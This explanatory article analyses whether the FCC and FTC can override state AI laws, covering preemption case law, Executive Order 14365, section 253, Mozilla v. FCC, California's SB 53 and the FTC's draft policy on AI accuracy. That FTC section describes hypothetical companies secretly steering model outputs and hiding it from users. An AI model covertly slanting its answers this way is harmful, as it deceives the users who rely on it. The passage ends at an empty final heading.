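# Can the FCC and the FTC override state AI laws?

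## What is claimed, and when can a federal agency override a state law?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communication by wire and radio, including telephone service, broadcasting and cable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy. Since 2025, the Trump administration has argued that these two federal agencies can displace state laws on artificial intelligence without a new act of Congress. The FCC would do so by adopting a national disclosure standard for AI models. The FTC would treat a company as deceiving consumers if it changes its AI's outputs to satisfy a state law.

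States have written most of the country's AI law, so it matters a good deal whether federal agencies can override it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in a primer, counted 38 states that adopted AI legislation in 2025. Some of these laws make companies tell people when they are dealing with AI. Others require safeguards against discrimination, or human oversight when an insurer decides whether to authorize care.

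The claim has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that the FCC and the FTC can use their existing powers to void state AI laws now, so a company could immediately stop complying. Ordinary preemption law is enough to show that this is wrong. The weak version is that the agencies can start proceedings that might displace some of those laws after several more steps and at least one court case. This is hard to dispute, since an agency can inquire into nearly anything.

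### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces a state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes "the Laws of the United States" the supreme law of the land. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the Supreme Court read that phrase to cover both federal statutes and the regulations that agencies properly adopt under them. Agencies regularly override state laws through such regulations, and the FCC has done so before.

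Sometimes Congress writes the displacement into the statute, and lawyers call this express preemption. The Communications Act of 1934, the FCC's founding statute, has a clause of this kind in Section 253, which bars state and local rules that prohibit telecommunications service. Where the statute has no such clause, a court may still find conflict preemption. One kind of conflict is impossibility: if a federal rule required a notice on every chatbot and a state banned the same notice, no company could obey both. The other kind is obstruction, where a company could obey both laws but the state law gets in the way of what the federal law is for. (Courts also recognize preemption of a whole field that Congress has regulated so thoroughly as to leave the states no room. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so that doctrine has little to work on here.)

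Ropes & Gray expect the administration to rely mostly on obstruction. Under the Supreme Court's test, the state law must obstruct the purposes and objectives of Congress. A president's preference for light AI regulation does not count unless Congress has put it into a statute.

### An agency needs a grant of power from Congress

The leading case on agencies is *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986), which concerned the depreciation of telephone equipment. Telephone companies recover the cost of their equipment through the rates they charge, a portion each year as the equipment loses value. In the 1980s, this depreciation was 10 to 15 percent of the revenue companies needed from in-state service. The FCC feared that some states' depreciation schedules would not let companies recover their investment, which would frustrate its policy of building a competitive industry. It therefore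 ruled that its own schedules overrode the states', even for setting in-state rates. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed by a vote of 5 to 2.

The FCC's defenders had relied on the Communications Act's opening statement of purpose, which refers to a rapid and efficient nationwide network, and on a section that requires the FCC to prescribe depreciation charges. But a third provision denies the FCC jurisdiction over "charges, classifications, practices, services, facilities, or regulations" connected with in-state service. The justices held that a general statement of purpose could not override a specific limit on jurisdiction, and that the depreciation section was not clear enough to do so either. Even if its policy was good, the FCC still needed authority from Congress. The Court wrote that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers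 power on it, and that it "may not confer power upon itself."

Under the rule of delegated authority, an agency can preempt state law only when it acts within the power Congress has given it. The agency's authority has to be established before any argument about conflict, because if the agency had no power to make the rule, there is no valid federal rule for the state law to conflict with.

A supporter of the administration could fairly distinguish the 1986 case because Congress had expressly barred the FCC from the subject at issue there, whereas no statute forbids the FCC or the FTC to deal with AI. But that difference doesn't save the strong claim, because under the Court's reasoning an agency first needs a grant of power from Congress, and the lack of a prohibition is not a grant.

 

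Agencies have won when Congress clearly gave them authority. In *New York v. FERC*, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to the federal energy regulator and upheld its order because the Federal Power Act "unambiguously" gave it jurisdiction over electricity transmission between states. In the Louisiana opinion, the Court distinguished earlier cases that the FCC had won. In those cases, states had tried to stop customers from connecting their own telephones, and the in-state and interstate parts of the matter were inseparable.

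Until recently, a federal agency had a large say in how far the power Congress gave it reached. Under a 1984 decision called *Chevron*, courts had to accept any "permissible" reading of a silent or ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of the statute themselves, and the Court said that deferring to an agency is "least appropriate" when the ambiguity is about the agency's own power.

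Under *Loper Bright*, where the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, courts still respect that choice and check only that it stays within the bounds of the agency's authority. An agency's view can also persuade a court, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Historically, courts gave the most respect to readings that an agency adopted around the time Congress passed the law and then kept. A reading that links the Communications Act of 1934 to AI models, adopted some ninety years later, meets neither condition.

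Even a valid federal rule would not by itself release companies from state law. Ropes & Gray stresses that businesses must keep obeying a state AI law until a court invalidates it. A company may raise preemption as a defense when a state prosecutes a violation, or sue the responsible state official beforehand. Another state or the federal government may also sue the state that passed the law. In each case a judge decides, and under *Loper Bright* the judge must consider the agency's view but need not defer to it.

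### From the failed moratorium to the AI Action Plan

The administration's allies first tried to override state AI laws through Congress. One version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large budget package of 2025, would have preempted state AI regulation for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tried and failed to advance compromise language, the trade publication Construction Dive reported. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

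On July 23 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies. A short passage on state law in AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) asks the FCC to find out whether state AI rules "interfere with the agency's ability" to do its work under the Communications Act. The passage asks for a study of the FCC's existing work and does not mention a national standard for AI models.

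The plan calls for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, and of old FTC orders and settlements, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation." It does not give the FTC a role in preempting state AI laws or suggest that the FTC Act might override them. Nor is it generally hostile to state legislation. The same passage says the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, although it would also steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

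Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, welcomed the plan the same day. *Trump Administration Eyes FCC Power Over State AI Laws*, in the broadcasting trade publication Radio Ink, went further than the plan's text and described the FCC item as a signal of potential preemption. A commentary from the technology institute at Georgetown Law called the instruction "absolute nonsense," arguing that the FCC has no power over AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) was more cautious and predicted legal challenges whose outcome would depend on how the agencies asserted preemption.

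Republicans in Congress tried again in the autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were seeking support for preemption language, which would likely be added to the annual defense authorization bill. That attempt also failed. Ropes & Gray suggest that the two refusals could show that Congress does not intend to stop states from regulating AI.

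The Senate's rejection of the moratorium in 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1934, so opponents of the administration should probably not rely on it heavily. The Louisiana case supports this caution. The FCC's side argued there that Congress had once dropped a draft clause protecting the states' power over depreciation, and the justices were not persuaded. The moratorium's failure still matters because it left the agencies with no new authority.

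### What the executive order tells each agency to do

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) described it as "a new and parallel line of attack" after the failures in Congress. The order's opening section criticizes having 50 different regulatory regimes and state laws that embed "ideological bias" in AI models. Its example of such a law is the original Colorado AI Act of 2024, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination and which Colorado has since replaced.

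Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that "existing Federal regulations" preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. Trump did not name those regulations. As Ropes & Gray point out, the Attorney General's judgment cannot preempt a state law; the task force needs a statute or a valid regulation to rely on in court.

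Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. These two categories match the tasks the order gives the FTC and the FCC. Being listed does not invalidate a law, but it can expose the state to a lawsuit and, under section 5, to the loss of some federal broadband money, which would put pressure on the state without preempting its law.

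Section 6 requires the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override any state laws that conflict with it. The FCC could decide against a standard and still have done everything Trump asked. The chairman has 90 days from the publication of the Commerce list to open the proceeding, so the deadline isn't set until the list is out.

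In Section 7, Trump made something close to the strong claim for the FTC, whereas he made only the weak claim for the FCC. The section gave the FTC's chairman 90 days from the order to issue a policy statement on how the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to AI models. The statement "must explain the circumstances" in which the ban preempts state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs. Klapper and colleagues summarized this as a duty to consider whether the FTC Act preempts such laws, but the actual wording is stronger. It presupposes that the Act already preempts some state AI laws and leaves the agency to say when.

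The FCC's legal tool is potentially stronger than the FTC's. If Congress has given the FCC the necessary power, a disclosure standard could be a binding regulation, which can preempt state law. A policy statement from the FTC would only explain how the agency understands the law and plans to enforce it. Telling the agency to explain a legal conclusion does not make the conclusion correct, and after *Loper Bright* a court would interpret the FTC Act for itself. The FTC released a proposed version of the statement on July 1, 2026, well past the deadline.

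In section 8 Trump asked two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety, on most aspects of data centers, and on the state's own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation. Klapper and colleagues noted that the order does not explicitly promise that the task force or the agencies will leave child safety laws alone. The request for a statute also casts some doubt on the strong claim, though an administration may reasonably want a statute as insurance. Section 1 casts more doubt on it by describing the other measures as what to do "until such a national standard exists," an admission that there was none in December 2025.

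### Why the order itself displaces nothing

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It can change the law for people outside the government only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Trump invoked the Constitution and laws of the United States in general terms and cited no statute that lets a president set aside state AI laws. Ropes & Gray concludes that the order has no preemptive force because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized.

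The drafters seem to have known this. Section 9 says that nothing in the order shall "impair or otherwise affect" the authority the law grants an agency, and that officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law." Such clauses are routine in executive orders, but here they mean that the order left the FCC and the FTC with the same power over state AI laws on December 12, 2025 that they had on December 10.

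### Congress as of December 2026

Only Congress can enlarge a federal agency's power to override state laws, and it has not done so. Several bills would have preempted state laws directly. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said in a release carried by Capitol Releases that states would keep full power over how people deploy and use AI, for instance in hiring, housing or health care.

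On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build, and that the preemption had no end date. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

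The bills have since moved away from preemption. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand, as would the two other major proposals on advanced AI, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Obernolte was still talking to Trahan in early December but had not formally joined the revised bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January.

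## Can the Federal Communications Commission override state AI laws?

The FCC has not overridden any state AI law or proposed a rule that would do so. In September 2025, it asked the public whether state AI laws get in the way of building and running telephone and wireless networks. Separately, Trump's executive order told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. That standard would need a different legal basis, and the FCC does not appear to have started on it. People easily confuse the two efforts, partly because FCC chairman Brendan Carr has discussed both in much the same terms.

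### What Carr has said

Carr spoke to reporters after the FCC's monthly meeting on July 24, 2025, the day after the White House published its AI Action Plan. He said "it's possible" that the agency could use its existing authority to preempt state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *FCC Signals Possible Preemption of State AI Laws, Citing Communications Act Authority* (2025). Communications Daily's *Carr* (2025) reported that a team run mainly out of the agency's Office of General Counsel would look into it.

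In September, at the SCTE TechExpo, a cable industry trade show in Washington, Carr cited the FCC's power to preempt rules that "effectively prohibit the provision of telecom services." He added that states and cities might be regulating "a portion of AI services" too heavily, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Shortly before the FCC's meeting on September 30, he described a narrower plan, saying the agency would look for AI laws that "inhibit infrastructure build investment," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. The difference matters because the statute Carr was relying on, section 253 of the Communications Act, protects telecommunications service, so a law that burdens only AI services does not violate it.

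On December 12, the day after Trump signed the executive order, Carr posted on X that the FCC would open a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing five days later, he promised only to be "open-minded" about the assignment (FedScoop, 2025, *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order*).

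### The infrastructure inquiries of September 2025

On September 30, 2025, the FCC voted unanimously to open two proceedings about obstacles to building networks. Both included questions about AI, according to Bonner and Tate, lawyers at the firm HWG. The proceeding on wired networks was a notice of inquiry, which an agency uses to gather information without changing any rules. In it, the FCC asked whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses ..." effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications service. The proceeding on wireless networks was a notice of proposed rulemaking, mostly about permits. There, the FCC asked how state AI rules keep companies from using AI to run better networks, and invited commenters to "provide legal theories" for preempting those rules.

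That invitation suggests that the FCC had no theory of its own. The agency was much more confident about permits and fees. It had already tentatively concluded in the wireline inquiry that it could set standards for when local requirements break the law.

### What section 253 covers

Congress added section 253 to the Communications Act in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. The FCC's *Build America* (2026), a set of proposed rules that followed the wireline inquiry, lays out how the provision works. Under subsection (a), no state or local law may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone's ability to provide telecommunications service. Subsection (b) spares competitively neutral rules that are necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting public safety or consumers. Subsection (d) directs the FCC to preempt a law that violates these provisions, after notice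 and public comment, but only as far as necessary to correct the violation. (Subsection (c), which protects local control over streets and other public rights-of-way, has little bearing on AI laws.)

A state law can violate section 253(a) without mentioning telephones. The FCC has used section 253 against exclusive franchises, duplicative fees and indefinite freezes on construction permits. Its test is whether a law materially inhibits a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal environment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of the FCC's 2018 rulings under that test. In an earlier case involving San Diego County, the court held that the mere possibility of a prohibition is not enough to violate the section.

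Most state AI laws would easily pass this test. If a state requires employers to check their hiring software for bias, a phone company can check the software or screen applicants some other way, and its customers' calls go through either way. If a state requires customer service chatbots to identify themselves as machines, the company only has to add a line of text.

The FCC would have a stronger case against a state law that required a person to approve every automated decision. Networks reroute traffic around failures in fractions of a second, so a phone company could not obey such a law and keep its service running properly. Section 253 might well let the FCC preempt the law, but only to the extent that it blocked telecommunications service. Hospitals, landlords and AI developers would still have to obey it.

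The wireless provision, section 332(c)(7), is narrower still. It limits how state and local governments regulate the placement, construction and modification of wireless facilities such as cell towers. A state law about chatbots or hiring software doesn't regulate those facilities, so it's hard to see how the provision could apply.

### The trade groups and the states

INCOMPAS, a trade association of network companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the inquiry. INCOMPAS argued that the preemption under discussion was "targeted" because it would not regulate AI models in general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). The group wanted the FCC to consider state laws that limit AI in network management, fraud prevention or permit automation. It also mentioned call routing, customer service and "workforce management." The Chamber pointed to AI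 that optimizes networks and repairs faults automatically.

The argument for preemption under section 253 is that AI is becoming part of how carriers deliver service, so restricting the AI can restrict the service. This is plausible for call routing but much less plausible for workforce management, which every large employer does. A state minimum wage law also raises a phone company's costs, and it would be strange to read section 253 as voiding that law.

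The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, all Democrats except those of Tennessee and Utah, responded on December 17, 2025. In their *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), they objected that the FCC had not defined AI, named any state law it might preempt or identified any actual effect on telecommunications. They described AI-enabled technologies as "users of telecommunications" rather than a threat to building networks. They also pointed to state laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software and consumer scams, none of which limits anyone's entry into the telephone business.

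Their best point is the lack of evidence, since section 253 requires an actual or effective prohibition. They also argued that AI is an information service, a category outside the FCC's regulatory authority, but this matters less here than they suggest, because section 253 depends on a law's effect on telecommunications service, whatever the law regulates. For example, the FCC can act when a city refuses to issue a permit to dig up a street, even though the permit isn't a telecommunications service.

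The attorneys general also overstate the danger in places. They warned that the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer whose brief contained citations invented by AI. Such discipline has no effect on telephone service, so section 253 would not override it even if read broadly. The example is a better criticism of the FCC's wording, because "govern or limit uses of AI" could describe almost any rule about software.

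The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a similar objection with two other advocacy groups, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Free Press. According to EPIC (2026), the groups argued that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules and that preemption would be unwise and unpopular. EPIC made similar arguments on its own in the wireless proceeding in January 2026. The argument about unpopularity would not help a court interpret section 253, though it might influence Congress.

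### The 2026 proposal left AI laws out

In June 2026 the FCC turned the wireline inquiry into proposed rules. Under these rules, the FCC would presume that a state or city violates section 253 if it takes more than 120 days to act on a company's application to use public rights-of-way. The rules would also tie fees to the government's actual costs, count goods and services that cities demand from companies toward fee limits, and stop cities from adding requirements because a cable also carries other services. None of these proposals concerns AI laws, and the FCC's recap of its 2025 questions omits the one about AI. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) discusses permits and fees and does not mention AI.

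The FCC has not formally ruled out acting on AI laws. It wrote in a footnote that it was still considering whether to start cases against particular state and local requirements. Replies to the proposed rules were due on November 5, according to an FCC notice (2026). To add a rule on AI laws, the agency would probably have to publish a new proposal first, because the current one gave states nothing on that subject to respond to.

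One part of the proposal helps the case for preemption. The FCC argues that section 253 still protects a cable that can carry telephone calls when it also carries broadband. ACA Connects, a trade group of smaller cable and internet companies, told the agency that state regulation of broadband prices could lead a company to abandon such a network. A company could make the same argument about an AI law that raised the cost of broadband. But it would need evidence like what the FCC collected on permits, such as T-Mobile's description of an Ohio city where 70 people in 13 departments review a single application.

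The FCC's power to preempt whole categories of laws at once is also disputed. The agency tentatively concluded that it can adopt general rules under section 253, and noted that courts have not treated subsection (d) as the only way to enforce the section. Anna Gomez, the Democrat among the three commissioners, voted for the proposal but doubted that conclusion. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026), she read subsection (d) as authority to preempt individual laws case by case, and asked whether the broader reading would survive *Loper Bright*. If Gomez is right, the FCC would have to address state AI laws one at a time and prove how each affects telecommunications.

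### The disclosure standard is still waiting for a list

The FCC's 90-day deadline to open a proceeding on the disclosure standard still depends on the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws. Commerce missed its March deadline, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had neither completed nor announced the list. The list was still missing on June 22, according to Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who described the FCC as "in limbo" in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

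No later report indicates that Commerce has published the list or that the FCC has opened the proceeding. The FCC has therefore not missed its deadline, but almost a year after Carr's post on X, it has apparently not done what he announced. The FCC can open an inquiry on its own initiative, so Carr does not need to wait for Commerce.

Jung thinks the administration changed its strategy in March, when the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws. Public debate has also shifted toward federal legislation. At a conference in Washington on December 1, a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and EPIC's director debated how far a federal statute should override state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

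### Can the FCC regulate AI developers?

Section 253 lets the FCC remove state barriers to telecommunications service, but it doesn't let the agency require anything of AI developers. It therefore can't support the proposed disclosure standard, which would apply to AI models. To impose that standard, the FCC would need Congress to give it power over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Communications Act separates telecommunications from information services. Telecommunications means carrying information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content." A phone call is the standard example. An information service offers a way of "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information by means of telecommunications. The FCC can regulate telecommunications carriers closely, including their prices and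 practices, but it has no comparable power over information services.

A chatbot looks like an information service because it answers a user's question with text that nobody sent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reached the same view in DWT (2025) and called the statutory basis for the disclosure standard "unclear." The attorneys general cite a 2025 decision in which the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, noted that everyone agrees websites and online platforms offer information services.

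Bloomberg Government reported that no legal precedent suggests the FCC has direct regulatory power over AI. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by the communications policy advocacy group Public Knowledge, went slightly too far in arguing that the FCC has never claimed authority over anything relating to AI. In February 2024 the agency ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls with artificial voices cover voices made with AI. But those restrictions come from a statute about telephone calls, and they give the FCC no power over how a company trains a model or reports on its safety.

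### *Mozilla v. FCC*

The closest precedent involves net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules. Under new leadership, it later reclassified broadband as an information service, repealed most of the rules, and barred states from adopting their own.

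In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld most of that decision but struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had given up the authority it needed to preempt the states when it reclassified broadband. The state attorneys general quote the court's central holding that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law."

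The FCC is in a weaker position on AI than it was on broadband in *Mozilla*. It had regulated broadband and knew the industry in detail, but it has never regulated AI developers. A policy of leaving AI alone would not help it, because the court in *Mozilla* rejected the idea that an agency can deregulate a service and then forbid the states to regulate it.

The court struck down the blanket ban without deciding whether any particular state law conflicted with the FCC's order, so the agency could still argue that a specific law is preempted because it conflicts with the order. But there is no valid federal order on AI for a state law to conflict with.

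### The best case for FCC authority

*Mozilla* also helps the administration, because the court left in place a disclosure rule that the FCC had imposed on companies it classed as information service providers. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, it kept the requirement that broadband providers disclose how they manage their networks. It based that requirement on section 257 of the Communications Act, which concerns barriers that keep small businesses out of communications markets and expressly mentions information services. When states insist that AI is an information service, they therefore strengthen the argument that it fits the wording of section 257.

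This is a better argument than anything in section 253, but it probably fails. Section 257 required the FCC to remove barriers using its authority under other parts of the Act, which suggests that Congress did not mean the section to grant new regulatory power. The section concerns small businesses trying to enter a market, and safety reports from the largest AI developers have little to do with that. The *Mozilla* court also reviewed the FCC's reading under the deferential *Chevron* standard, which no longer applies. And although the court upheld the disclosure rule, it still struck down the FCC's ban on state laws.

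The FCC could also cite its regulation of cable television in the 1960s, before any statute mentioned cable. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1968 because cable affected broadcasting, which Congress had told the FCC to regulate. Courts have since required a clear link between such rules and one of the agency's statutory duties. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington overturned an FCC order against Comcast, which had slowed file-sharing traffic, because the agency had not shown that link. If the FCC could not regulate how an internet provider handled traffic on its own network, it would struggle to claim power over how an AI company tests its models.

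The attorneys general add that a federal agency needs clear authorization from Congress to upset the balance between national and state power or to decide a question of great economic importance. That rule would make it even harder to find authority over the AI industry in a statute that doesn't mention AI.

### What would happen to California's SB 53?

California has adopted more AI regulation since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law that most resembles the proposed FCC standard. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, the day before the FCC opened its inquiries. It covers developers of the models that require the most computation and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.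 These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Section 253 would not preempt SB 53, because having to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from offering telephone service. An FCC disclosure standard would threaten the law more directly. For example, the FCC might require a short annual report and declare that states may not require more.

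If Congress had given the FCC power over AI developers, that declaration could displace much of SB 53. Without that power, the standard would be invalid and California's law would stand. Even a valid standard that set only a minimum would leave most of SB 53 in force, since a company can file one report with the federal government and a longer one with California. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, which makes a conflict on that point easier to avoid.

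The executive order also objects that some disclosure laws may compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. A federal disclosure standard would have the same problem, and DWT notes that even an act of Congress on AI would face these limits. If the First Amendment bars California from making a developer publish its safety practices, it also bars the FCC from doing so.

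## Why does the Federal Trade Commission say that obeying a state AI law could deceive consumers?

Unlike the FCC, the FTC already has power over most companies that sell AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, with no exception for software. The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect the most accurate answer available, so a company that quietly adjusts its system to satisfy a state law gives users something else and has probably deceived them.

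This argument works well against a company that makes a specific false promise about its product, but it is much weaker as a claim about AI companies in general, because most of them have promised less than the FTC suggests.

### The test for deception

The FTC has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

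In a typical AI case, the FTC compares a company's advertising with its product. It acted against DoNotPay for promoting a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one, and against Workado for exaggerating how well its software detects AI-written text. As the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains, the agency only has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers, not that it misled anyone.

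### The FTC's argument, step by step

The FTC set out its theory in a draft published in July 2026, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It first says that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems give the best output they can within the limits of technology and resources. For the explicit claims, it cites advertisements, which according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure," xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion," and similar language from OpenAI. The claim is also implicit because people buy AI to solve problems, so selling it suggests that it will try to solve them.

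The second step in the FTC's argument is that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accuracy unless someone tells them otherwise. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC points to people's trust in AI on health, money, education and relationships. The agency also cites a finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time," a figure that PPC Land traces to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research.

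The FTC next discusses "steering," which means deliberately designing a system to pursue an aim that users did not request and would not expect. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC exempts hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limitations, but a company could still deceive people by misstating how often its model hallucinates.

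A company might steer its AI system because a state has pressured it to. The FTC's draft policy statement treats such steering as potentially deceptive even when the company is trying to comply with state law, according to the summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC's example is the revised Colorado AI Act of 2026, which it says in a footnote "poses many of the same concerns" as the 2024 original. The agency describes a hypothetical company that sacrifices accuracy for "so-called 'equity'" to avoid liability in Colorado, then hides the loss of accuracy from its customers.

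The last step is the least controversial. If a company really has deceived its customers under federal law, "Colorado made me do it" is not a defense. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that want the FTC to withdraw the draft, accept this much. They dispute whether there is any deception to defend. (Whether Section 5 would also displace the state law is a separate question.)

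### How a company could avoid liability

A company may pursue aims other than accuracy if it clearly tells people that it is doing so. The FTC would not accept a disclosure buried in the terms of service, and probably would not accept a one-time notice that later marketing obscures. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and adjusts the rankings to meet a state's discrimination law. It could display a notice saying so whenever an employer opens the rankings. Steptoe thinks such a notice could let a company comply with both the FTC Act and the state law. Arnold & Porter is less sure in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), because the FTC has not said whether a general statement that outputs comply with antidiscrimination law would be enough. The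 firm also reads the draft as covering the expectations of people a company uses the system on, such as its employees, who may never see what the vendor told the buyer.

The FTC is therefore objecting to secrecy. On its own theory, a company that obeys a state law and says so has deceived nobody.

### The draft came months late

Trump's executive order gave the FTC until March 11, 2026 to issue the statement. The agency released a draft on July 1, after a 2-0 vote by its two Republican commissioners. It published the draft in the Federal Register on July 7 (91 Fed. Reg. 41638) and took comments until July 31. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in the agency's press release that the comments would help it "formulate a final policy" (FTC, 2026).

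At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC document as a proposed policy statement. The latest event in the Digital Policy Alert tracker (2026) is the close of the comment period on July 31.

Some web pages wrongly report that the FTC issued its AI policy statement on time. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026) dates the statement to March 11, as does the site's daily digest, *News March 11 2026* (2026). The digest also reports that the Commerce Department published its list of "onerous" state laws that day, but the department had still not done so in late June. The site may have mistaken the deadlines for publication dates.

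Even a final version would only be guidance, and normally the least binding kind, as the law firm BCLP (2026) notes. But Section 5 already applies to AI companies, so the FTC could test its theory in court without a final version if it found a suitable defendant.

### Has anyone been misled?

Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), complained that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The FTC doesn't legally need to identify a victim, since the test is only whether something is likely to mislead. But the lack of one is still a serious weakness in the evidence, because the FTC is making a factual claim about what millions of people believe.

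Public Knowledge and its two partners point out that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data for that claim. In the same draft, the FTC reminds companies that they need evidence for what they say about their products. The 90 percent figure doesn't provide the missing evidence, because people may skip fact-checking when they trust the company's motives or only want a recipe.

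The best evidence for the FTC's side comes from *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank. It cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults use chatbots and 60 percent read AI summaries in search results. Pew also found that people click on a source cited in these summaries only 1 percent of the time. In another study, participants rated human and AI text about equally competent and trustworthy. FDD argues that users who rely this heavily on an answer would want to know about hidden influences on it, so failing to disclose them could be material.

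This is a reasonable argument about materiality, since people probably do care whether their chatbot is secretly slanted. But the surveys measure reliance, which doesn't show that people expect neutrality, because they also rely on newspapers they don't consider neutral. FDD is also mainly worried about foreign propaganda, and wants companies to label answers that lean heavily on Chinese, Russian or Iranian state media. A company whose model picks up propaganda by accident hasn't deliberately steered its answers, so the FTC would have to widen its theory to cover this.

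### What have AI companies promised?

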